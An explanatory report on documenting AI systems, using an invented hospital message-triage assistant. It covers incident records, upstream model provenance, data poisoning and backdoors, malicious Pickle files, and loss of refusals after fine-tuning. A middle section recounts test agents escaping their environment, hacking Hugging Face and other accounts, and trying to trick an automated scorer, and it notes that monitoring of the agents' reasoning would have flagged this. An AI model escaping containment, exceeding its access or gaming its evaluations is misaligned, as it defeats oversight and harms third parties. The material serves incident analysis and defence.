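The date, the system's name and version, and the actions taken are all optional. That suits a form that anyone can submit, because a patient may not know that the assistant exists, let alone its version number. Leaving them optional makes less sense in the hospital group's own records, because without the date and version nobody could match the incident to the change log or tell whether a later update had fixed the fault. Perset and colleagues allow organisations that adopt the format to make more criteria mandatory, and the group should do so for these three.

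The format also has no separate entry for whether anyone told the patient, and it does not replace an investigation. Perset and colleagues designed it to help governments compare incidents and spot patterns, and they acknowledge that organisations with privileged access may need to provide more information about causes.

Staff also need to recognise an event as an incident before they can record it as one. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed eight criteria for deciding when to escalate an AI incident and applied them to ten cases, ranging from cyberattacks to psychological harm. They concluded that design flaws can make such criteria systematically miss incidents, and that the criteria work only with supporting infrastructure, including clear definitions. At the hospital, a rule to report "serious AI errors" could fail if a nurse opened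 the stroke message late, blamed a busy shift and never checked the message's label.

### How the break-in at Hugging Face became public

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Both companies published accounts, beginning with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and the first statement from OpenAI (2026). The fullest summary from OpenAI is in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compares it with the findings of outside investigators. Together they give this sequence:

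| Date in 2026 | What happened or became public |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders responsible did not know about the message board. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests. |
| 11–13 July | The break-in at Hugging Face was at its height. |
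| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected its own data. |
| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and to discover that its agents were responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its involvement. |
| Late July | Hugging Face published a detailed post-mortem, and OpenAI added two updates to its statement. |
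| 5 August | OpenAI staff described the message board at a security conference. |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a 37-page report. METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, published a 91-page analysis. |

Hugging Face's first disclosure is a good example of an early report. The company reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and that it had found no tampering with public models. It said it was still checking whether the break-in had affected partners' or customers' data, advised users to replace their access tokens, and acknowledged that it did not know which model was behind the attack. Hugging Face could have completed all seven mandatory OECD entries that day, but only because the system's name is not one of them.

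OpenAI disclosed its role within about a day of discovering it, but about seven weeks had passed between the first warning signs and the alert on 19 July. OpenAI now accepts that some of those signs should have triggered an earlier response. It had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but had not run it on these tests. When OpenAI later ran the current version on records of the incident, it found that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents were in an internal evaluation, which falls outside Rao and colleagues' definition of post-deployment monitoring. An organisation that begins monitoring a capable model only at release may therefore be too late.

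OpenAI has since introduced a rule with a clear threshold, owner and action. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The published explanation also changed. On 21 July, OpenAI stated that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood later told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers, and had attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. Anyone who treated the July statement as final would have recorded the wrong motive. OpenAI dated its July updates and placed them above the original text, so readers can see what it added and when. One update also disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. According to Fortune (2026),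 Hugging Face's post-mortem was 23 pages long. Forlini found it more technical than OpenAI's report.

OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, which is unusually good access. But it asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their analysis did not cover the warning signs in May or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems. Forlini also points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the agents' prompt. Without the prompt, outsiders can't judge how far the instructions contributed to what happened.

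Most of this disclosure seems to have been voluntary. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that a state official told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under California's frontier AI law. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The legal commentators Arnold and Llerena argue that the case shows that better information-sharing requirements are needed.

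A detailed account of one incident also does not show how many others there were. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and created a framework for disclosing further cases. In July it had said that it had found nothing else as severe as the break-in at Hugging Face. To check that claim, outsiders would need a list of all the incidents, with dates and severity ratings.

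## What should be recorded about a model that someone else trained?

The hospital group can count missed messages and have its portal repaired, but neither the group nor the software firm trained the language model inside the assistant. It is an upstream model, which means that another organisation made it and the product is built on it. Any fault in the model may have carried over into the assistant, and the nurses would see only the effects.

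### Training data that nobody downstream has seen

Most downloadable models come with little information about the text they were trained on. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced about 152,000 models on Hugging Face back through the earlier models that their makers had named. Nearly all had at least one "like" from a user, but only about 40,000 (26%) could be linked to a named training dataset. Even a named dataset may be only one of several. The hospital's firm therefore can't tell whether the original model was trained on much writing by older people. A lack of such writing might explain some of the misses among patients over 75.

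Someone may also have tampered with the training data. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the training text so that the model learns a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

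Frontier models are much larger than these, and producing gibberish is a crude behaviour to teach. In a smaller experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The firm's fine-tuning might have the same effect, but the firm can't rely on it. Attackers can also plant a backdoor through the fine-tuning data. When Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the total.

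The firm's test would probably miss a backdoor, and the score would stay at 93%, because none of the 400 messages is likely to contain the trigger. An attacker could also alter a finished model without touching the training data, then upload the copy under a familiar name. For that kind of tampering, a record of where the file came from is more useful than a test score.

### Model files that can run code

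Some file formats store instructions for rebuilding a model as well as its numbers, and loading such a file can run code that an attacker has put there. The best known is Pickle, a Python format. Newer formats such as Safetensors hold only data. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found Pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%).

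Scanners can check a file before anyone loads it, but they raise many false alarms. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files that Qin and colleagues tested. These included all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". Staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore them. Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the harmless ones. Because the same team built the scanner and the benchmark, DITTO may do less well against attacks they did not foresee.

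The firm can avoid most of this trouble by choosing a data-only format, and it should record that choice. If it has to use Pickle, it should scan the file and record the scanner, its version, the date and the result. Neither precaution protects against poisoned training, because a backdoor is in the model's weights, which any format stores unchanged.

### Licence labels and licence texts

A model's licence may restrict how people use the model or require them to credit its maker. Jewitt and colleagues checked 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences, which allow almost any use if users pass on the licence text and copyright notice. The full licence text was missing for 95.8% of the models, and only 3.2% had both the text and a notice. The firm can't pass on a notice it never received, and the licence may not cover using the model without one. Jewitt and colleagues describe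 this as a legal risk, but they did not count lawsuits.

Licence restrictions can also disappear on the way to the customer. An earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. If the original licence forbade medical use, the hospital group might not learn this from the firm's own licence. The firm should save a dated copy of the original text, since a label on a web page is easy to change.

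### What fine-tuning can undo

Developers train general-purpose models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken those refusals. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on material such as mathematics, computer code and legal text, in 16 combinations. Averaged across seven benchmarks, refusal rates fell in 15 of the 16 resulting models, by 0.3 to 64.5 percentage points. The type of data did not reliably predict the size of the drop. Fine-tuning on code barely affected one model and caused the largest drop in another.

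Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model as a clinical assistant on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Its score on medical exam questions barely changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a developer who checked only medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals. A repair that took under five seconds brought the refusal rate back to 72.0% without lowering the exam score. A cruder repair cut the refusal rate to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%, which is a good reason to retest after a repair too.

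The hospital's assistant can answer only "urgent" or "not urgent", so refusals matter much less there than a loss of judgement would. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter model with a medically fine-tuned version of it. Both models were tested on clean clinical cases, then on versions in which the patient's account contradicted the objective findings. The fine-tuned model reversed 14 of the 28 judgements it had got right on the clean cases, and the original reversed nine of 33. The samples are small, and the 95% intervals (33% to 67%, and 15% to 44%) overlap. The fine-tuned model also did worse at recognising clinical priorities under stress, reversing 29% of its correct judgements compared with 21% for the original. That task is close to the assistant's, and patients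 do play down serious symptoms, for example by writing "it's probably nothing" before describing a stroke.

Fine-tuning can make a model more safe or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that medical fine-tuning consistently improved safety in one family of models, UltraMedical, and reduced it in three others. In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (2026), Khan, Winecoff and colleagues studied 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found that models often improved on some safety tests while getting worse on others. The firm therefore can't assume that the original developer's results, good or bad, still hold after fine-tuning.

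The content of the fine-tuning data also matters. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, researchers fine-tuned several models on 5,000 pairs of real customer-support messages about bookings. Strong refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits, and the damage was worst when the messages still contained personal data. The firm trained on patients' messages, so its record should state whether it first removed names and other personal details.

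One retest may not be enough. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), from a project that the National Research Council Canada ran for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, calls for several rounds of fine-tuning as well as repeated testing. Repeating the fine-tuning shows how much the method's results vary, which would be worth the extra work if the firm planned to retrain every few months. Repeated tests matter more to the hospital group because it is buying only one version.

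### Version changes behind an interface

A downloaded model stays the same until someone replaces the file. But many companies use models through an API, an interface that sends each request to the provider's computers, and the provider can change the model without telling anyone.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 of these connections, from ten providers, for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to possible first words or word fragments of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model has not changed, so the researchers looked for large, sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose files anyone can download, where customers might expect more stability. When they asked some of the providers about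 earlier shifts, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

The 37 changes are therefore unconfirmed, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It costs about 14 cents a year per connection, but it needs an interface that returns probabilities. Only 23% of the interfaces that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the model's replies and costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable methods. Its trial covered 131 connections.

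The hospital group has the same problem if the assistant runs on the firm's servers, because it has only the firm's word that version 2.1 is still in use. It could send the same 50 invented messages every night and compare the answers. A small change to the model might not alter any of the 50 labels, so the group should ask the firm to return the model's confidence score with each label.

### NIST's actions on third-party models

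NIST's profile for generative AI covers these risks in two subcategories. MANAGE 3.1 calls for organisations to monitor the risks and benefits of third-party resources regularly, and to apply and document controls. MANAGE 3.2 calls for them to monitor pre-trained models "as part of AI system regular monitoring and maintenance". NIST suggests 14 actions:

| Action | What NIST suggests | In the hospital case |
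|---|---|---|
| MG-3.1-001 | Apply the organisation's risk tolerance and controls to third-party data and models, and reassess risk measurements after fine-tuning | The 95% requirement applies to the fine-tuned assistant, whatever the original scored |
| MG-3.1-002 | Test for value-chain risks such as data poisoning, malware, labour practices and privacy compliance | The firm checks files before loading them |
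| MG-3.1-003 | Reassess a model after fine-tuning or connecting it to a source of documents, and before uses that initial testing did not cover | The firm retests before the assistant sorts messages about children |
| MG-3.1-004 | Review training data for weapons information and intellectual property, remove it where appropriate, and deal with outputs that reproduce training data | Mostly a job for the original developer |
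| MG-3.1-005 | Review system cards, model cards and similar documents | The firm lists what the original's description leaves out |
| MG-3.2-001 | Use techniques that help to explain the model's behaviour | The firm checks which words lead to an "urgent" label |
| MG-3.2-002 | Document how the organisation adapted the model | The firm describes its fine-tuning and keeps a copy of the original |
| MG-3.2-003 | Document the pre-trained model's data sources, potential biases, architecture and training process | The firm copies what is public and marks the rest unknown |
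| MG-3.2-004 | Evaluate problems that users report, and use them in updates | Nurses report wrong labels |
| MG-3.2-005 | Filter out harmful, false or illegal content | Little use with two possible labels |
| MG-3.2-006 | Monitor generated content in real time and alert people to deviations | An alert if the share of "urgent" labels jumps |
| MG-3.2-007 | Use recommendations from boards or committees | The hospital's patient-safety committee reviews the trial |
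| MG-3.2-008 | Have people review content where appropriate | A nurse opens every message |
| MG-3.2-009 | Retire or retrain models that perform outside defined limits | The medical director stops the trial if an urgent message waits too long |

MG-3.2-003 is the most demanding action for the firm because it covers details that perhaps only the original developer knows, such as how long the original model's training took. If the firm can't get a detail, it can record "not disclosed" and the date it asked. NIST also notes, under MG-3.2-002, that access to the unmodified model helps in finding the cause of a fault. If the assistant handles some type of message badly, the firm can test the original model on the same messages to see whether the fault was already there.

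None of the 14 actions includes recording exactly which file an organisation downloaded, and without this record, all its other records could describe the wrong model.

### Hashes, signatures, lineage and bills of materials

After downloading the model, the firm calculates a hash of each file, compares it with the value the developer published, and records it. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single parameter gives a completely different one. Anyone who later has the files can repeat the calculation. A match shows that the files are identical, but it doesn't show who made them, because an attacker who controlled the download page could replace both the file and the published hash.

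A cryptographic signature deals with that problem. The developer creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. It then calculates the file's hash and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The firm uses the public key to check that the signature fits the file. If it does, someone with the private key signed this file, and nobody has changed it since. This shows that the file came from the developer only if the firm got the public key from somewhere an attacker could not have altered and the developer kept the private key safe.

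A valid signature makes it much harder to pass off an altered copy of a model as the original, but it does not show that the model is safe. A reputable company could unknowingly train a model on poisoned web pages and then sign it, and every check would succeed. Amironesei and Dunietz include an optional signature among their template's identifying fields, but no separate entry for a hash.

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so the original developer's signature is not valid for the firm's version. The firm has to sign its own files and link them to the original model through a lineage entry, which should give the original's name, version and hash and describe each modification. The hash identifies the original model precisely, but it can't prove that the firm's model was derived from it, so the lineage is still only the firm's claim.

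An AI bill of materials collects this information in a machine-readable list. For the assistant, it would include version 2.1, the original model, the fine-tuning data and the software that runs the model. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, come from ordinary software, and both can hold hashes. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, records components, licences and origins, and its newer AI and dataset profiles can also record relationships, such as which dataset a model was trained on. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, lists a model as a component and can attach a model card to its entry.

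A list of each product's components is most useful when someone discovers a flaw in the original model. A hospital group with 40 AI products could search its lists and find out in minutes which products contain that model. However, the group can't tell from a list whether it is complete, because nothing marks a component that the supplier left out. Jewitt and colleagues add that these list formats depend on reliable licence information, and most of the models they checked did not have it.

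| Record | What it shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | This file is identical to the one on record | Who made it |
| Signature | The holder of a certain key issued this file, and it is unchanged | That the model is safe or accurate |
| Lineage | Which models and modifications the developer says it used | That the statement is true |
| AI bill of materials | Which components the supplier has declared | That the list is complete |

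### The hospital assistant's upstream record

The firm's record for the original model, again invented, might look like this:

| Entry | The firm's record |
|---|---|
| Source | The developer's name and official download page. Downloaded on 12 January 2026. |
| Version | The developer's version number and release date |
| Hash | SHA-256 value for each file. All matched the published values on 12 January. |
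| Signature | None, because the developer does not sign its files |
| Format | Data only |
| Licence | Full text saved on 12 January. It permits commercial and medical use. The firm must pass on the text and the copyright notice. |
| Training data | "Public web text and licensed books", according to the developer. The firm asked for a list of sources on 15 January and received no reply. |
| Supplier's test results | Benchmarks of general knowledge and coding. No results for patients' messages. |
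| Changes by the firm | Fine-tuned on messages that nurses had sorted, after the firm removed names, addresses and telephone numbers |
| Retest on the 40 urgent test messages | The original, with written instructions, caught 27. Version 2.1 caught 32. |
| Retest with symptoms played down | The original caught 24. Version 2.1 caught 22. |
| Events that trigger a retest | New fine-tuning, a new version of the original, compression, a change in the software that runs the model, a reported security flaw, a new group of patients, or a monitoring alert |
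| Last updated | 16 November 2026 |

For the second retest, the firm rewrote the 40 urgent messages so that the patients made light of their symptoms. Version 2.1 caught two fewer than the original, which could easily be chance. Its drop from its own earlier result is more serious. If it missed ten messages that it had previously caught, and caught none that it had previously missed, a result this one-sided would occur only about once in 500 times (2 × 0.5¹⁰), assuming each change was equally likely to go either way. The firm's reported 80% therefore seems to depend on patients describing their symptoms plainly.

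Compression should be one of the triggers because it can damage a model in ways that an ordinary test misses. Shen and colleagues tested a model whose parameters were stored at lower precision, which makes it cheaper to run. It got 39 of 40 clean priority cases right, matching much larger models. But its score for extracting medical facts fell by 60% when irrelevant detail surrounded them.

When a new version arrives, the firm should compare it with the old one message by message. Suppose version 2.2 uses a newer release of the original model and catches 34 of the 40 urgent messages, two more than version 2.1. It catches five that version 2.1 missed, but misses three that version 2.1 caught. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to three would occur about 73% of the time, so this is little evidence of an improvement. The firm should still examine the three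 new misses, because nurses who have learned which messages version 2.1 gets wrong may not expect them.

### What the firm and the hospital must tell each other

Barrett and colleagues offer a useful rule for dividing the work. An organisation should take on a risk-management task if it has enough information or ability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the chain. The firm can retest the model and read the original developer's notices. Only the hospital group can see what happened to a patient whose message waited. The contract could build on the monthly count of missed messages like this:

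| From | To | Information | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Hospital group | Upstream record and bill of materials | Before signing, and after every change |
| Firm | Hospital group | Notice of a new version, with retest results | 30 days before the change |
| Firm | Hospital group | Any security flaw or licence problem in the original model | Within one working day of learning of it |
| Hospital group | Firm | Missed urgent messages by type, with the time and the assistant's version | Monthly, or within one day if a patient came to harm |
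| Hospital group | Firm | Changes to the portal, the nurses' procedure or the mix of patients | Before the change where possible |
| Firm | Original developer | Faults that the firm can reproduce in the original model | As soon as it has reproduced them |

The last row is easy to forget, but if the nurses discover a fault, the original developer will learn of it only through the firm. Other products built on the same model may have the same fault. The developer should also share information with the firm, and EU law requires many model developers to inform the companies that build on their models.

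The contract should also specify what the firm may do with the hospital's reports. If the firm fine-tunes the assistant on the missed messages, they can no longer serve as a fair test, and patients' words may end up in a product that other hospitals buy. The group could withhold some of its missed messages from the firm and use them to test each new version.

### When the supplier discloses little

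The firm may have only a standard licence from the original developer, and permissive licences usually provide the model "as is", with no promise that it works. The hospital group has no contract with that developer, so it can bargain only with the firm. For third-party AI in general, NIST mentions checks before purchase, requests for software bills of materials, service-level agreements and reports by outside auditors. The group could also require the firm to name the original model, keep to a fixed version, allow independent tests and pay for losses caused by an upstream fault.

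The firm can't disclose what it doesn't know, but a contract can require it to list those unknowns, so that the hospital at least doesn't take missing information to mean that no problem was found. Compensation is also worth less here than in most purchases, because it would come after a patient had been harmed.

The group can replace some of the missing information with its own tests. It can measure how many of its own recent urgent messages the assistant misses without knowing the training data, and the nightly set of invented messages can reveal at least some unannounced changes. But no practical amount of testing would rule out a backdoor, and none would show whether the firm has the right to use the model. A procedure that limits the damage from any fault, such as the rule that nurses open every message within eight hours, protects against a backdoor better than testing does.

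Sometimes the group should refuse to buy. Undisclosed training data is a weak reason on its own, because refusing on that basis would rule out most of the models on offer and leave nurses reading messages in order of arrival, which has its own risks. If the firm won't name the original model, the group has a stronger reason to refuse, since it could not tell whether a newly reported flaw affected the assistant. The strongest reason is that the firm insists on changing the model without notice, because the group would not know in January whether its December test results still applied.

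## How should the records be presented to different readers?

By mid-November, the firm and the hospital group have test results, a residual-risk statement, a monitoring record and an upstream record. An auditor might read all of them, but a nurse with 30 unopened messages won't, and a sick patient shouldn't be expected to. Most readers need something much shorter that helps them make one particular decision.

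| Reader | What they receive | Form | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement officer | Results by type of message, the upstream record with its gaps, and the terms for notice of changes | Four-page summary with the full test report attached, under a confidentiality agreement | Whether to buy, renew or renegotiate |
| Clinician | Which urgent messages the system tends to miss, and what to do about unmarked ones | Half a page beside the message queue, with a notice whenever something changes | How far to rely on a label |
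| Patient | The fact that software sorts messages, the likely wait, and when to phone instead | A few sentences above the box where patients type, and the history of their own message on request | Whether to write or phone, and whether to contest a delay |
| Regulator | Test methods and results, the residual-risk statement, monitoring results and serious incidents | Indexed file with a machine-readable copy | Whether the evidence supports the stated use |
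| Security team | File hashes, bill of materials, scan results and known flaws | Machine-readable list with restricted access, plus alerts | Whether to install, isolate or switch off the assistant |

All five documents should take their figures from the same records and name the same version of the assistant. Otherwise they may contradict each other, as the summary and main text of one Anthropic system card did.

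### The missed messages in two versions

The hospital group could report the first four weeks of monitoring to its nurses like this:

> From 5 October to 1 November, the assistant failed to mark 11 of 81 urgent messages as urgent, or about one in seven. The portal had cut off the end of four of these, a fault its supplier fixed on 6 November. Watch for patients who play down their symptoms. In a test, the assistant missed 8 of 40 plainly worded urgent messages, but 18 of 40 when we reworded them to sound less serious. It may also miss more messages from patients over 75, though we have tested too few to be sure. Open every message within eight hours, even if it is labelled "Not urgent". If a label is wrong, overrule it and press "Report". This notice covers version 2.1 of the assistant and was updated on 16 November. Please send questions to the nurse manager.

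The patients' version begins with what to do:

> Call an ambulance if you have chest pain, trouble breathing or sudden weakness. If you need help today for anything else, phone the clinic. Do not send a message. Software helps our nurses choose which messages to open first. It makes mistakes. In October, it missed about 1 in 7 urgent messages. Nurses try to open every message within 8 hours, but it can take longer. If you think your message waited too long, phone us. We will tell you how the software marked it and when a nurse opened it.

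Nurses get the counts as well as the rate because "11 of 81" shows how little evidence there is so far. *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) describes an expert who thought a model did well on one group of texts, then reconsidered after noticing how small the group was. Patients get "1 in every 7" instead of 14% because people who struggle with numbers understand risks better as frequencies than as percentages, according to research cited in *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025).

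The patients' version leaves out the possible weakness with older people's messages. This is debatable, since a patient of 80 might well want to know, but the evidence comes from ten messages and the advice to phone is the same at any age. The group could put the finding on a linked page and explain there how uncertain it is.

### Eight qualities and their costs

Amironesei and Dunietz recommend eight qualities for public documents about models and datasets. The failures below are invented.

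| Quality | What it means | A failure in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Factual, precise and based on evidence | The summary gives 93% as the share of urgent messages caught |
| Comprehensible | Clear to its intended readers, and as plain and short as possible for the public | The patients' notice mentions "false negatives" |
| Informative | Detailed enough for readers to act on | The notice mentions the software but not the likely wait |
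| Judicious | Limited to what is relevant and fit to publish | A sample message lets neighbours recognise the patient |
| Fresh | Up to date with the latest version | In January, the nurses' page still describes version 2.1, though the clinics now use 2.2 |
| Interoperable | In a common structure and format, for people and for machines | The security team can't search the firm's list of components alongside other vendors' lists |
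| Findable and available | Easy to locate, with few steps or approvals | Patients see the notice only after sending a message |
| Maintainable | Made of separate parts that are easy to replace | Someone has to correct the same figure by hand in five documents |

Amironesei and Dunietz also name four trade-offs, three of which involve the amount of detail. More detail can expose private or proprietary information, or help an attacker. It can overwhelm readers and take more work to write. It also makes a document harder to keep current. The fourth trade-off is that recording decisions throughout a project gives better results than writing everything up at the end, but takes more staff time.

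Each organisation can settle trade-offs, such as the one between freshness and detail, according to its own objectives. A hospital group, for example, should put freshness ahead of detail on its page for nurses, because they will act on what they read there. Its file for the regulator can be long, because the regulator has the time and training to search it.

### Layers and machine-readable copies

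Separate versions for each audience are easier to understand but take more work to maintain. Amironesei and Dunietz suggest two ways to make a single document serve several audiences. A clear structure lets people skip parts, and progressive disclosure gives readers a short version first and lets them open more detail. For example, a patient could follow a link from the notice to a page about the software, and from there to the firm's public model document.

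Evaluation Cards, a system by Reuel and colleagues, presents the same data in two views. The default "summary mode" is for regulators, policy staff and other non-technical readers. A "research mode" adds the settings and methods. If a record lacks the settings used to prompt a model, research mode lists the missing fields, while summary mode displays the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

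The two modes draw on interviews held between February and April 2026 with 12 people from nine organisations (the paper also gives the number as ten). Nearly all the technical evaluators asked whether they could reproduce a result. Every policy participant wanted to know who had reported it and mentioned the need for clear takeaways, because policy staff have little time to piece together technical details. Reuel and colleagues also showed participants the tool and describe the response as generally positive. One participant called the time it saved "huge". The interviews are useful evidence of what such readers want, but the interviewers recruited people through their own networks, and a systematic usability study is still to come. All the participants worked in AI or in policy, so the interviews don't show what the hospital group's patients would understand.

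Layers also make it easy to hide bad news. Summary mode gives each benchmark a fixed place for its "main caveat", alongside what it measures and whom it is for. The hospital group could similarly require the first layer to include any fact that would change a reader's decision. The nurses' page would then keep its warning about patients who play down their symptoms, even if someone wanted to shorten the page.

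Amironesei and Dunietz recommend both human-readable and machine-readable documents, which may be the same file. Machine-readable copies help people search for models and compare them. They can include free text under broad labels such as "intended use" or "evaluation results". With a machine-readable copy, the hospital could also store the figure of 11 missed messages once and insert it automatically into every document, so that a correction would reach all the readers.

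### Notices of change and readers' reports

A notice of change should explain what changed, why, and what the reader should do differently. For the portal repair, the nurses' notice might read, "Since 6 November, the portal has passed on complete messages. You no longer need to check long messages for missing lines." The procurement officer also needs to know about the repair, because the October results include a fault that no longer exists. The group should also keep the old documents, clearly marked as old, because a patient who contests an October delay needs to know what the hospital was telling patients then.

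Readers often notice errors before the writers do. Dhar and colleagues propose that every evaluation report come with a procedure for challenging its claims. The procedure would include a submission form, a named team, published criteria for reviewing challenges, and deadlines for replies. If a challenge proves right, the developer should correct the report or run further tests. Dhar and colleagues found no such structured procedure in the documentation of OLMo 2, Qwen3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google's troubleshooting guidance for Gemini pointed users to a developer forum.

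The hospital needs more than one reporting channel. Nurses can report a wrong label with a button, which takes a second and automatically records the version. Patients need a phone number, since someone whose online message went unread may not want to send another. The security team needs a private address where outsiders can report a flaw before attackers learn of it. Amironesei and Dunietz add that organisations can build trust by publishing the feedback they received and what they did about it. Publishing this would also show nurses that somebody reads their reports.

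### Do readers understand model cards?

Crisan and colleagues first showed several kinds of model documentation to ten experts in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. All ten doubted that an analyst without training in the field would understand a standard model card or know how to act on it. The team then interviewed 20 such analysts, who all used machine-learning models at work, about the card for a model that classifies texts as positive or negative. Almost half could not correctly explain what the model did. Four thought it sorted texts in some general way but could not predict its output, and three of those who explained it correctly were unsure of their answer.

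The analysts then tried an interactive card, which let them enter their own sentences and see how the model performed on different groups of texts. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to read and understand than the standard card. The study's setup favoured the interactive card, because everyone saw the standard card first, only the interactive card was demonstrated to them, and the team running the study had designed it. Still, much of the improvement came from features that any document could have, such as plainer language, a short summary and a better layout, so the hospital's firm could copy these without building anything interactive.

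Neither card did much to make the analysts think about harm. One analyst asked about unintended uses, "how would I know what [is] unintended?" A warning is probably more useful if it describes a specific action. The firm's warning, for example, rules out closing a message that no nurse has read.

Bogucka and colleagues ran a larger test with 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the US public. Each participant wrote an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system, using either a full impact assessment report or a short card that described the system's risks and benefits in plain terms. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. This shows that even experts can work better from a short document, which is a reason to give the procurement officer a summary too. However, it does not show that the card led people to the right decision,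 because a good email can support a bad system.

Short documents may reduce readers' trust in the AI. Bogucka and colleagues cite a study by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts found longer model cards harder to understand, but the short version made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy.

Clearer information can also justifiably lower trust. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) describes an experiment with charts explaining biased models. Some charts explicitly showed the model's output and how strongly and in which direction each feature influenced it. These details improved comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, and reduced trust by 0.26, a small one. Lower trust was the right response because the models were biased. If the hospital group chose between two drafts of its notice by asking patients which was more reassuring, it might pick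 the less informative one.

### Do people choose better-documented models?

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) tested whether documentation affects a model's popularity. They chose 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had little or no documentation, and a team member who worked at Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each. The cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The median card on the site in 2025 had about 238 words, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025).

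The team added the cards in two batches in November 2022 and compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. In the second batch, of 16 models, average weekly downloads rose by 29% (95% interval 11% to 48%), while downloads in the comparison group did not change significantly. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the 2.4% rise in its comparison group.

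Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but this explanation is weak because the three weeks after the second batch included the same holiday. The larger batch showed no benefit, so the study gives only modest support to the idea that better cards attract users. Downloads also don't measure whether people chose a suitable model. A good card should sometimes discourage people from using a model, as the firm's card would if it led a children's clinic to look for a different one.

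### The case against relying on disclosure

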